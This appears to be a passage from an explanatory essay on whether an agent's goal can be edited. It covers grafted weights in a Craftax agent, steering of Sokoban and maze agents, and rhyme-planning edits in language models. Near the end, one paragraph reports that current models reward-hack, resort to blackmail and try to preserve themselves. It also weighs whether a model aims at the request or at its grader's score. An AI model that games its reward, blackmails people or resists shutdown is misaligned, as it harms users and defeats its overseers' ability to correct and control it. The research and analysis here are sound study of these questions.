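For each scheme, he then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. If *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is a weight in the original agent and *θ*′<sub>*i*</sub> is the same weight after the extra training, the grafted agent has

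*θ*′<sub>*i*</sub> if |*θ*′<sub>*i*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>| is among the *k* largest changes, and *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> otherwise.

When *k* was between about 500 and 50,000 (0.01% to 1% of the weights), the original agent did as well as the retrained one on the new objective, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

When Bush repeated the extra training five times on the same objective with different random levels, the lists of most-changed weights overlapped substantially, whereas random lists would have shared almost no weights. Lists for similar objectives, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also overlapped. He could usually graft two objectives at once, averaging any weights they shared, and the agent then pursued both.

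### Reflexes without long-range planning

In Bush's interpretation, the agent has retargetable reflexes but no long-range reasoning that can be pointed at a new goal. A reflex here is a direct association between a situation and an action, such as mining coal when coal is nearby. Training on a coal reward may just strengthen the associations that lead to coal. Each objective had its own set of weights, and Bush had no way to write a set for an objective the agent had not practised. If the agent had a general planner, one might expect to find a common set of weights that determines its target, and to be able to set that target to anything.

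The objectives were also familiar to the agent. In the ordinary game, it earns a reward the first time it completes any of the first ten on the list, and placing stone on water or lava helps it move around. Gathering iron takes several steps, but the agent has already learned each one. It could succeed by following its usual habits until it came across iron.

Grafting also falls short of the test of retargeting because the grafted weights may contain new skill as well as a new goal. Like the redrawn arrows in the maze table, they are few, but they come from 50 million steps of practice on the new objective. Bush calls the evidence on whether they are "goal weights" inconclusive.

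A cleaner test would set a goal that the agent had never practised. One researcher began working towards this with a small agent on a four-by-four grid. Training alternated between rewarding the agent for picking up a blue key and for picking up a purple one, switching every 15 rounds. At first the agent needed more than 15 rounds to learn either task, but once it had learned both, its average return was usually above 0.9 by the end of each phase. The agent must have kept something useful for both tasks through each switch, but that could just be the ability to walk to a key and avoid the moving obstacle. The researcher hoped to find the part of the agent that specifies the colour and edit it so that the agent would collect, for example, a yellow key, but had not yet made that edit.

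### What a failed edit can mean

If steering fails, as it did with Bush's probes, the agent may have no goal representation, or the method may have missed it. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show that a method can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's goals. They trained small networks to cross a grid with an upper and a lower route to the same destination, then tried to make them prefer one route.

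A common steering method collects activations from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour and adds the difference between their averages to the network's activations. At the fork, this difference is exactly zero because the network has no memory. Its activations depend only on its current observation, which is the same whichever way the agent is about to go. Including later squares makes the difference nonzero, but it then reflects where the agent is after choosing rather than what made it choose.

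Poupart and colleagues instead use the vector

*v* = average of (*G* − *b*) ∇<sub>*h*</sub> log *π*(*a* | *o*).

Here *G* is the later reward for the wanted behaviour, *b* is a typical reward for comparison, and the last term is the direction in which changing the activations most increases the probability of action *a* given observation *o*. The two routes begin with different actions, so this term differs between them even though the activations are the same. The table shows how often the network took the route the experimenters wanted:

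| Method | Upper route wanted | Lower route wanted |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Difference of averages | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Retraining the weights | 86% | 92% |

COAST and K-Steer are more elaborate methods that also learn from contrasting activations. Bush's vectors could have had a related problem. A probe that predicts coal may detect that the agent is standing next to coal, and adding that signal would not necessarily make a distant agent look for coal. The maze agent's cheese vector avoids this because it compares two pictures, so the difference exists before the agent makes any choice.

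The gradient method's success is only weak evidence that the network contains a goal. The method searches directly for changes that make the wanted actions more likely, and it could find them even in a network that only stores a score for each action. The edits also changed the agent's route but left its destination the same. This is also true of the edits in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which made a Sokoban agent carry out a worse plan.

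The same caution applies to Poupart and colleagues' chess experiment. They used Maia, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating, and made separate vectors for forks, pins and skewers by rewarding it for finding the best move in 40 puzzles of each type. On new puzzles, a vector multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 (geometric mean), and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. Even the type that benefited least from a combination gained about 1.5 times as much as it did from its own vector, so the vectors' effects probably overlap a good deal. The vectors made the network better at choosing moves that win material, which good players already look for. None of them set a new goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible.

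A goal can also be spread over more of the network than the edit reaches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model that moved around a grid. The experimenters replaced its activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else, so that a different move was best. Replacing the activations in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, while replacing them in all layers always did. An experimenter who tried only single layers might have concluded that the model didn't represent the goal. But replacing every layer is almost the same as changing the input, so the change in moves doesn't show that the goal is separate from everything else in the network.

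The size of an edit matters too. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that replacing one layer's activations in language models had less than 2% of the effect of replacing that layer and all later ones. Steering vectors of natural size were similarly weak. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in one model and 26 times as large in another. Many of the single-channel edits in Heist also needed values outside the network's normal range, though setting regions to zero did not. An edit of natural size may therefore fail even though the network contains the information, and a very large one may work through a mechanism the network never uses on its own.

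A failure is more informative if the same method has also been tried on a network known to have an editable variable. A network trained by Shih and colleagues could serve as a model for this test. They trained it to track a changing state, with supervision on the intermediate steps, and it developed an internal value that they could overwrite. The network then applied the next operation to the new value. If a method could find and change a goal stored in this way but found nothing in the Craftax agent, that would be much better evidence that the Craftax agent has no such goal.

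## Steering that changes the behaviour but not the goal

A successful edit can be hard to interpret. If an experimenter changes a few activations and the agent then walks somewhere else, the agent may have a new goal. It may instead have kept its old goal while the edit changed its route, gave it a false map of its surroundings, or changed only its next move.

### Four kinds of edit

Suppose we knock some openings in the walls of the ten-by-ten maze, so that there are several routes between most squares. A walker has a map *b*, which shows what it takes the maze to be like, and a goal *g*, which is to reach the exit marked on the map. It works out

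*p* = *M*(*b*, *g*),

where *p* is the whole route. Its next action, *a*, is the first move on that route. The walker keeps to the route until it meets a wall, finds itself off the route, or gets a new map or goal. Then it plans again.

The exit is in the top-right corner, and the best route goes up from the walker's square. An experimenter makes a single edit, and the walker goes left instead. Overwriting any of the four quantities could have this effect:

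- An action edit changes *a* to "left".
- A plan edit replaces *p* with a longer route to the exit that begins with a step left.
- A belief edit changes *b*, for example by marking the exit in the bottom-left corner.
- A goal edit changes *g* to "reach the bottom-left corner".

The first move is the same in each case, but the walker behaves differently afterwards:

| Edit | Where the walker goes | If a new wall blocks its way | If it gets a correct map |
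|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One step left, then to the exit | To the exit | To the exit |
| Plan | To the exit by the longer route | To the exit by another route | To the exit |
| Belief | To the bottom-left corner | To the corner by another route | To the exit |
| Goal | To the bottom-left corner | To the corner by another route | Still to the corner |

If its route is blocked, the walker plans a new route to the new destination after a belief edit or a goal edit, but not after an action edit or a plan edit. Correcting the walker's map then distinguishes a belief edit from a goal edit, because the walker keeps planning for the new destination only if its goal was edited.

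Some belief edits are easier to recognize. If the map shows a false wall above the walker, the walker also goes left but ends up at the exit.

These tests assume that the experimenter makes the edit only once. Repeating an action edit at every step can take the walker anywhere, but the experimenter must then know the route. Repeating a belief edit at every step prevents the walker from correcting its map, so the edit looks like a goal edit until the experimenter stops.

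### How a Sokoban network plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In the usual training setup, the reward is -0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, -1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level.

Researchers have studied how DRC networks play this game. A DRC network has three layers, each with 32 channels the same shape as the board, and it runs through the layers three times before each move. It also keeps activations from one move to the next, so it can store a plan. It has no built-in search procedure or knowledge of the rules.

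Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of one such network and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold parts of its plan. Many path channels stand for a single direction. If a "push right" channel has a high activation at some square, the agent will push a box right from that square.

Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a straight corridor, with a target on square 5. The finished plan is a high activation in the "push right" channel at squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network builds it with kernels, the small filters in its convolutional layers:

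1. Some kernels respond to the objects on the board. They activate the channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target.
2. Other kernels extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the box to square 2 and backwards from the target to square 3. The two parts now meet.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative activations, which stop a path from growing through them. If a path runs into a wall, the extending kernels carry the negative activation back along it. The path fades, and another can grow in its place.
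4. If two paths would push the box in different directions from the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

The kernels extend a path more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so the path usually turns only when it can't go straight. Separate channels represent moves that are more than about ten steps away, which lets the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square, one now and one later.

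Developing and comparing partial routes when a decision is needed counts as search. To check that the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other separately trained networks. Their account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

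### Edits to routes and moves

Bush, who ran the Craftax experiments, and four colleagues had earlier studied another DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". To edit the plan at a square, they added a probe's vector for the desired prediction to the activations there.

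The team built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long path. They added the vector for "never" along the short path and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way:

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Box takes the long path |
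|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Steering with random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of levels with two walking paths and 4% to 32% of levels with two box paths, though the results varied a lot between sets of vectors.

These are plan edits, and they are fairly impressive because the experimenters marked only the first square of the long path and the network had to plan the rest. But an edit counted as a success only if the agent finished the level, which requires the boxes to end up on the targets. The 98.8% success rate is therefore strong evidence that the edit did not change the goal.

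One could also call the "never" vectors a belief edit, because they close the short path much as a wall would. The distinction may be slight in a DRC network, since walls also work by lowering activations in the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative activations near a wall positive, and the network then planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a path was about to fade next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for the channels that hold distant moves and in 48.9% for those that hold nearer moves. In effect, it hid an obstacle, but the false path still led from a box to a target.

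They also ran a test that covers only the next move. At 10,000 points in play, they edited a group of channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

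Agent paths scored lower because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing with earlier-style probes scored 82.5% for box movements and 20.7% for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute these scores to the probes also picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The highest scores come from editing the channels closest to the output, which hold the next move and almost nothing else. These edits give an experimenter nearly complete control over one step, but they have the least to do with the goal, because the network then receives the new board and continues planning to put boxes on targets. If we ranked edits by how reliably they change behaviour, we would put these action edits first and might miss a goal edit altogether.

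Another experiment changed the planner but kept the goal the same, which is the opposite of retargeting. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths fade before they join. In a zigzag level, it failed on any board larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update its stored activations by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. A larger multiplier could make it get stuck on a wrong path.

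### A mesa-optimizer with one kind of goal

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have shown that some agents are mesa-optimizers, or learned optimizers. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The Sokoban network fits this description reasonably well, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires the system to explicitly represent an objective, and it is harder to say what that objective would be in this network.

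In an early description of the project, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) guessed that such a network would contain candidate plans and separate evaluations of how well each one served the objective. The network does contain candidate plans, but the same activation that represents a piece of a path also serves as its score, so there is no separate evaluation to replace. The slides describe this activation as "sort of a value function".

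This score also omits the training reward's penalty of 0.1 per step. A short path should therefore score higher than a long one, but the activations don't measure length. The network usually picks short paths because it completes them first. If a path grows by one square at each end in each round of computation, a path of 7 squares is complete after four rounds and a path of 13 after seven. By then, the short path has usually suppressed the long one.

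Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with a box that could reach its target by a short path or a longer one of length 13. They set the network's stored activations so that each path was missing only two squares. The network completed both paths and chose the longer one, although its six extra pushes reduced the reward by at least 0.6. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

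The preference for short paths is therefore a by-product of the kernels that build plans, and the network has no path-length setting that one could switch from "short" to "long". To make it prefer long paths in general, one would have to alter those kernels, which would produce a different planner. The same problem arose with the gradient-descent circuit, whose parts one could assign to either the goal or the machinery.

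Bush took a different view in *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, where he remarks in passing that Sokoban makes retargeting infeasible. He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that the game has only one task. He chose Craftax partly because it has no single end goal. His remark is compatible with the claim about mesa-optimization, because a network can search for plans even if its environment never requires it to pursue a different goal.

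"Infeasible" is too strong if it includes new instances of the goal, because the targets are in different places in every new level and the network plans for them without any change to its weights. Bush and colleagues also give examples of their agent planning in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appear or disappear during play, so the network also makes new plans for the same targets when something blocks a route.

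Drawing new targets covers more goals than it may seem to. If we want all the boxes in one corner of the board, we can draw the targets there, if the boxes can reach them. But targets only specify where boxes should end up. They can't specify that the network should use the fewest pushes. Nor can they specify which box goes on which target, since the boxes look alike. All 24 ways to match four boxes with four targets satisfy the original goal, so an edit that made the network switch from one to another would again be a plan edit. Neither team has shown the network pursuing a new kind of goal.

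The published scores also leave out the eight channels that mainly mark objects such as targets. An experimenter could try editing these channels to send a box to a square with no target. This might take more than one edit, because the network receives the picture of the board at every layer in every round, which would keep leading it to plan paths to the real targets.

### What the cheese channels represent

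The maze agent seems to provide the evidence of retargeting that the Sokoban experiments lack. Mini and colleagues changed one activation, and the agent often went to a part of the maze that contained nothing it had been trained to reach. They described the edited channel as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese.

CatGoddess, a commenter on Mini and colleagues' first account of the work, asked why the channel couldn't encode where the agent believes the cheese is. Moving the real cheese changes the channel's activations, and it should also change the agent's picture of the maze, but not its desire for cheese. On this reading, Mini and colleagues edited a belief, so the agent still wanted cheese but looked for it in the wrong place.

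One of the researchers replied that changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location is part of retargeting its cheese-seeking. They use "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place, provided that place moves with the cheese when cheese is present. Every motivation must consist of simpler operations that don't look like motivation, so the fact that one of them only records a position is not an objection.

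Part of this dispute is about how to describe the goal. If the agent's goal is "reach the cheese", the cheese's position is a belief, but if its goal is "reach this square", the position is the goal, and changing it selects a new instance. When the agent uses the position for only one thing, both descriptions predict the same behaviour. The example of the walker with the map seemed clearer only because we had already assigned the exit's position to *b*.

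The evidence is mixed. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector, the agent often behaved exactly as it did in the same maze without cheese, as if it could no longer see the cheese. This favours the belief reading, but in some mazes the two behaviours differed. Among the channels that follow the cheese, editing channel 88 works much like editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affects the agent only in certain parts of the maze. The researchers took this as a sign that each channel starts a slightly different cheese-seeking computation, but it could equally mean that several circuits use their own copies of one belief.

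The correct-map test is inconclusive for this agent. The agent has no memory, so if it finds that a square is empty, it can't remember this on the next step. The experimenters also have to repeat their edit at every step, so the agent never gets an uncorrupted view of the maze while the edit lasts.

CatGoddess also objected, on practical grounds, that false beliefs give poor control over a capable agent with complicated plans, whatever we call the edit. We can easily see which false belief would send a cheese-seeker to a given square, but it is much harder to find one that reliably makes an agent pet all the cats in its environment. For that, one would want to edit something like a utility function, if the agent has one. The researcher agreed that belief edits wouldn't give this sort of control, and said that the project was mainly about how training forms motivations.

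An edit can also make an agent better at reaching its goal without changing its goal or its beliefs. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* studied the last convolutional layer of the same network and found a channel whose high values push the agent to go up. In one set of mazes, the cheese was always in the bottom-right corner, so going up was rarely the right move. Setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The agent did better because the edit removed the push to go up, not because its goal had changed.

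### An experiment to separate belief from goal

To distinguish a belief about the cheese from a goal, we need an agent that uses the cheese's position for more than one purpose. Suppose we train a maze agent that is rewarded for reaching the cheese when the floor is white, and for reaching an exit without going near the cheese when the floor is grey. Suppose also that we find activations that track the cheese's position on both floors, and edit them to indicate an empty square.

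| What the activations represent | White floor | Grey floor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cheese is | Agent goes to the edited square | Agent keeps away from the edited square |
| Where to go | Agent goes to the edited square | Agent goes to the edited square |

The white floor repeats the original experiment and can't separate the two readings. The grey floor can separate them if the edited square lies on the agent's usual route to the exit, so that avoiding it requires a detour. We should also block that detour with a wall in some levels. An agent with a false belief about the cheese would find another way round, but one that we had only pushed into a different move would not.

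A goal edit in this agent would leave the cheese's position unchanged and switch the agent between approaching and avoiding it. On a white floor, the agent would keep away from the cheese wherever we put it. We still couldn't be sure that the edit had changed the goal, because it might have changed what colour the agent takes the floor to be.

The experiment with blue and purple keys in *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* avoids that problem. The grids come from the same distribution in both training phases, and nothing in them indicates which colour earns the higher reward. A difference between the agent after a blue phase and the same agent after a purple phase is therefore unlikely to be a belief about the grid. If researchers can't make the agent collect a colour it never trained on, they can instead copy the part that holds the goal from one version of an agent into another.

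If the copied part holds a goal, the agent should go to the key of the new colour wherever it is, and should take another route when the moving obstacle blocks its way. If the part holds a belief about where keys are, the agent should sometimes head for an empty square. If it holds only a habit, such as turning left at the start, the agent should repeat that habit even after the keys are shuffled. The grid is so small that an agent can reach any key with very little planning, so a successful transfer would show that the agent has a replaceable goal, but not that the goal directs a search.

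## Goal changes in language models, by prompt and by internal edit

Experimenters have struggled to give game-playing agents even one goal that the agents never practised. Anyone can try this with a large language model by typing a request. With the same weights, the model will write a sonnet, plan a holiday or repair a program, depending on the prompt (the text it receives).

METR, a research organization, measures how long a task such a model can complete on its own. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this chance is one half. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's regularly updated chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of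 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

One set of weights can therefore pursue many goals, including some that would take a skilled person two working days to achieve. But METR's tasks don't isolate the goal, because a new task usually comes with new files and often a new subject.

### Search, routines or written reasoning

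The model may produce this behaviour with one general search that takes its goal from the prompt, as the path-finder takes its end square. Or it may contain many separate routines and use the prompt only to select among them, as a walker with 100 tables picks the one for today's exit.

The planning may also take place mostly in the text. A model that reasons in writing can write a plan, find a fault in it and write a better one. The text then contains the candidate plans, and each pass through the network only has to produce a sensible next word. Such a system meets the definition of search used for the path-finder, even if no search happens inside the network.

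How to change a model's goal from inside depends on how the model plans. If it runs a general search, the search would have a goal to replace. If it uses a collection of routines, there might be no such goal, because each routine would have its own purpose built in. If it plans in text, the goal is also in the text, and editing the text can change it.

### The lookup-table reading

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme form of the idea that language models select among stored answers. On this sceptical view, the models approximate "Blockhead", a hypothetical system that the philosopher Ned Block proposed in 1981. Blockhead imitates intelligence by looking up every input in an enormous table of memorized answers.

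No real model could be a literal Blockhead, because it couldn't store a separate reply for every prompt. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens, while a very large model has about 10¹² weights. Any workable version of Blockhead needs routines that each handle a huge number of prompts.

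*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) holds that a model can do a task if "sufficiently similar" ones appear in its training data, and fails otherwise. A task's rarity should therefore predict failure better for models than for people. The paper's example is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules.

To test retargeting, we would keep the rules of chess and change the goal, since changing the rules alters only the environment. Selfmate problems do this by requiring White to force an unwilling Black to checkmate White. The pieces move as usual, but far fewer texts discuss how to reach this goal. The lookup-table theory predicts that a model good at ordinary chess problems would do much worse at selfmates of similar difficulty. Shah's view that a search's heuristics become fitted to one goal predicts the same, so a large drop wouldn't tell us which was right. A small drop would count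 against both, unless someone replied that selfmates are "sufficiently similar" to ordinary problems. To prevent that reply, the lookup-table theory needs a measure of similarity that is fixed before the test.

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, an essay from March 2026, proposes that a language model is a vast collection of shallow circuits that can pass results to one another. The circuits share the same weights through superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The proposal is meant to explain why systems as capable as today's don't seem to be the almost uncontrollable optimizers that the essay's author would have expected in 2019.

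The circuits are short because a transformer can take only a limited number of steps in one pass. For example, one operation in GPT-3 multiplies its input by a 12,288 by 12,288 grid of weights, so each result is a sum of 12,288 products. Adding these in pairs takes 14 rounds, since 2¹⁴ (16,384) is the first power of 2 above 12,288.

On this view, something equally shallow must choose which circuits to use, based on features of the problem that the network can detect quickly. The author thinks this fits how models behave when stuck. They often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to work out a new one.

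If the author is right, Wentworth's proposal can't be applied, because there is no central search with a goal to replace. Developers would instead strengthen the circuits they like and weaken the others, which ordinary training already does. The author guesses that a model with a trillion weights holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for thorough training to check nearly all of them.

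Many of the replies accepted the description but not the conclusions. One commenter thought the essay greatly overestimated superposition, because the hard part is fitting the circuits into the weights, not the information into the neurons. At the essay's upper limit, there would be a thousand circuits for every weight. This commenter expected shorter circuits that run in series, with each circuit's output determining which runs next, and thought that a large enough structure of these could be very agentic. Another pointed out that simple logic gates are shallow circuits too, and one can build any program from them. A third asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact to be "aligned".

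The essay is weakest on written reasoning, as its author admits. The author argued that a token carries only about ten bits from one pass to the next. A commenter replied that the network can also use its internal states from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. If an early layer computes a decision at one token, later layers can use it at every following token without the model writing it down. This works only for as many steps as there are layers, but it carries far more than ten bits.

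Even ten bits per token may be enough, since 34 tokens could supply the 332 bits needed to single out one plan in 10¹⁰⁰ if their contributions added up. The author considers this kind of argument and doubts that the contributions do add up. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, and the author concedes that long chains of reasoning could make the whole theory moot. In that case, the search would take place in the text, and shallow routines would carry out its steps.

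### Does a new prompt retarget a search?

Shah returned to the subject after OpenAI released its o-series, models that reason at length in writing before they answer. Another participant expected such models to gain much of their ability from an inefficient search, generating many attempts and keeping the good ones. One could then retarget the search by changing a single compact part, either the prompt or whatever evaluates the attempts.

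Shah agreed that this would work for near-future systems, and noted that one can already "retarget" any chatbot with a new prompt. But he didn't think this ability supported Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search inside the network. If prompting still worked for a superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem, which he found plausible. Wentworth's proposal is for the case where training has produced a system whose goal differs from its instructions. Shah also thought getting better results from longer reasoning was very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have such a goal.

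The two were partly talking about different goals. Suppose a model's only aim is to do what its user asks. A new prompt changes what the model believes the request is while its aim stays the same, so by the earlier classification it is a belief edit. Suppose another model's aim is to get a high score from whatever grades its work. A new prompt changes its behaviour too, because doing the task is usually the surest way to get a high score. We can retarget both models by prompt, and they behave alike until there is an easier way to get a high score than doing the task.

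Models sometimes take such easier ways. The lookup-table essay acknowledges that current models "reward-hack" (exploit flaws in how success is measured), though developers have reduced this. It also mentions models that resort to blackmail or try to preserve themselves. So the prompt alone doesn't govern what a model pursues. The author thinks these acts look opportunistic, since the models neither hide them carefully nor make them part of larger plans. That would fit a badly chosen routine, but a model with a rival goal and little ability to plan might act the same way.

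### Replacing a planned rhyme

Behaviour alone can't show what the prompt does inside the network, so researchers have looked inside it for targets they could edit. Rhyming verse is a convenient case, because a line must both make sense and end in one of a few words. A model could choose each word as it comes and find a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the last word early and write the line to lead up to it.

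In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To learn how the model produced this line, the team used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as a much larger set of simpler features, in this case 30 million.

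Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed the middle of the line as well as the end, because different words fit before "habit" than before "rabbit".

The team then suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green", trying each position in the text separately. The last word changed only when the edit was at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, after a first line about grey clouds and falling rain, the edited model wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

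Like moving the maze agent's target with one activation, this edit specifies only the destination. The feature for "green" contains no information about how to get there from rain clouds, so the network has to find the route.

The Anthropic team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed some or the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that the test of different positions used a single poem, and that the published account omits how strong the edits were. The model and the transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the exact experiment.

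### What open models do

Researchers have run similar experiments on open-weight models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning.

Their simplest test needs only one step of foresight. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. At the word "is", the models had features for "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying them by five often corrected the mistake.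 The effect was much weaker when they held all the other features fixed, so the planned word acts largely through other features that lead to "a" or "an".

Couplets were harder. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the old rhyme sound and added those for a new one at seven times their usual strength. The best models showed forward planning by producing the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without steering. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written by the steered and original models and had the steered model fill it in. It found the new rhyme equally often in both, so the steered lines did not seem to prepare for their new endings.

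Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive result with 23 models of 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered at a single token with the vector

*v* = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme).

In most models, the steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines had the correct one. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, stopped steering, and let the model complete what was left. The model then chose a word with the new rhyme about as often as it recovered the original rhyme from unsteered lines. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "bathed in a golden" clearly leads to "light".

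Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which may have been enough to produce the new rhyme regardless of the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the old rhyme, so only the words of the line could make one ending more likely than another. Their test is more sensitive to preparation, but a line would also pass if it suited the new rhyme only slightly better than chance.

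The newline turned out to be less important than it was in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's activations at the newline with those from a couplet with another rhyme. The table compares their results with those of similar edits:

| Model | Edit at the newline | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a feature for one word | 70% of lines end in that word | Lindsey and colleagues |
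| Gemma 2 9B | Add a vector for another rhyme | Somewhat weaker than the same edit at the last word | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | Replace one layer's activations | 63% of lines take the new rhyme | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B | Replace one layer's activations | Almost no lines take the new rhyme | Ma and Rui |
| Small models, up to 2.6 billion weights | Replace every layer's activations | 11 of 1,260 lines change rhyme, compared with 4 without the edit | Jacopin |

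The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In the Qwen and Llama models, the same replacement worked at the last word of the first line, so these models keep using that word while they write the second line. Ma and Rui could train probes to read the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest models of all three families, but replacing that information had almost no effect in two of those families. This is another reason not to treat something a probe can read as a goal the system uses.

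In Jacopin's small models, an edit meant to change the plan can change the next word instead, which makes it an action edit. When he injected a rhyme word at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the word came first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. His method looked for features that directly promote certain words, so it could have missed features that hold a plan. But replacing all the activations at the newline, which doesn't depend on finding the right features, failed too. Jacopin regards his results as limiting how far the original finding extends, not as refuting it.

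### Is the planned word a goal?

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet, and "rabbit" was one way to complete the rhyme. When the edit led the model to write "habit" instead, the couplet still rhymed. This makes it a plan edit under the earlier classification, like sending the walker to the same exit by a longer route.

Injecting "green" is different, because the resulting line usually doesn't rhyme. The model had the whole line to replan by dropping "green" and finding a rhyme, but in most cases it wrote towards "green" anyway. The word works like a goal within the line, but in the task as a whole it is a step that the model didn't check against the request.

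Swapping one rhyme sound for another is closer to editing the model's beliefs than its goal. The model still tries to rhyme, but as if the first line had ended differently. This is clearest when the experimenter replaces the activations at the last word of the first line, since those activations encode that word.

The planned word is therefore best described as a subgoal that the model sets for itself while following the prompt. These experiments didn't replace the request itself, for example by making a model that was asked for a rhyme avoid one. But Wentworth argued, in discussing subproblems, that a useful planner must accept targets it sets for itself, and Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a small mechanism of this sort. When given a planned word it would not have chosen, it composed a line to fit. It also represented two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", at the same time, though the experiments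 don't show that it compared the lines they would lead to.

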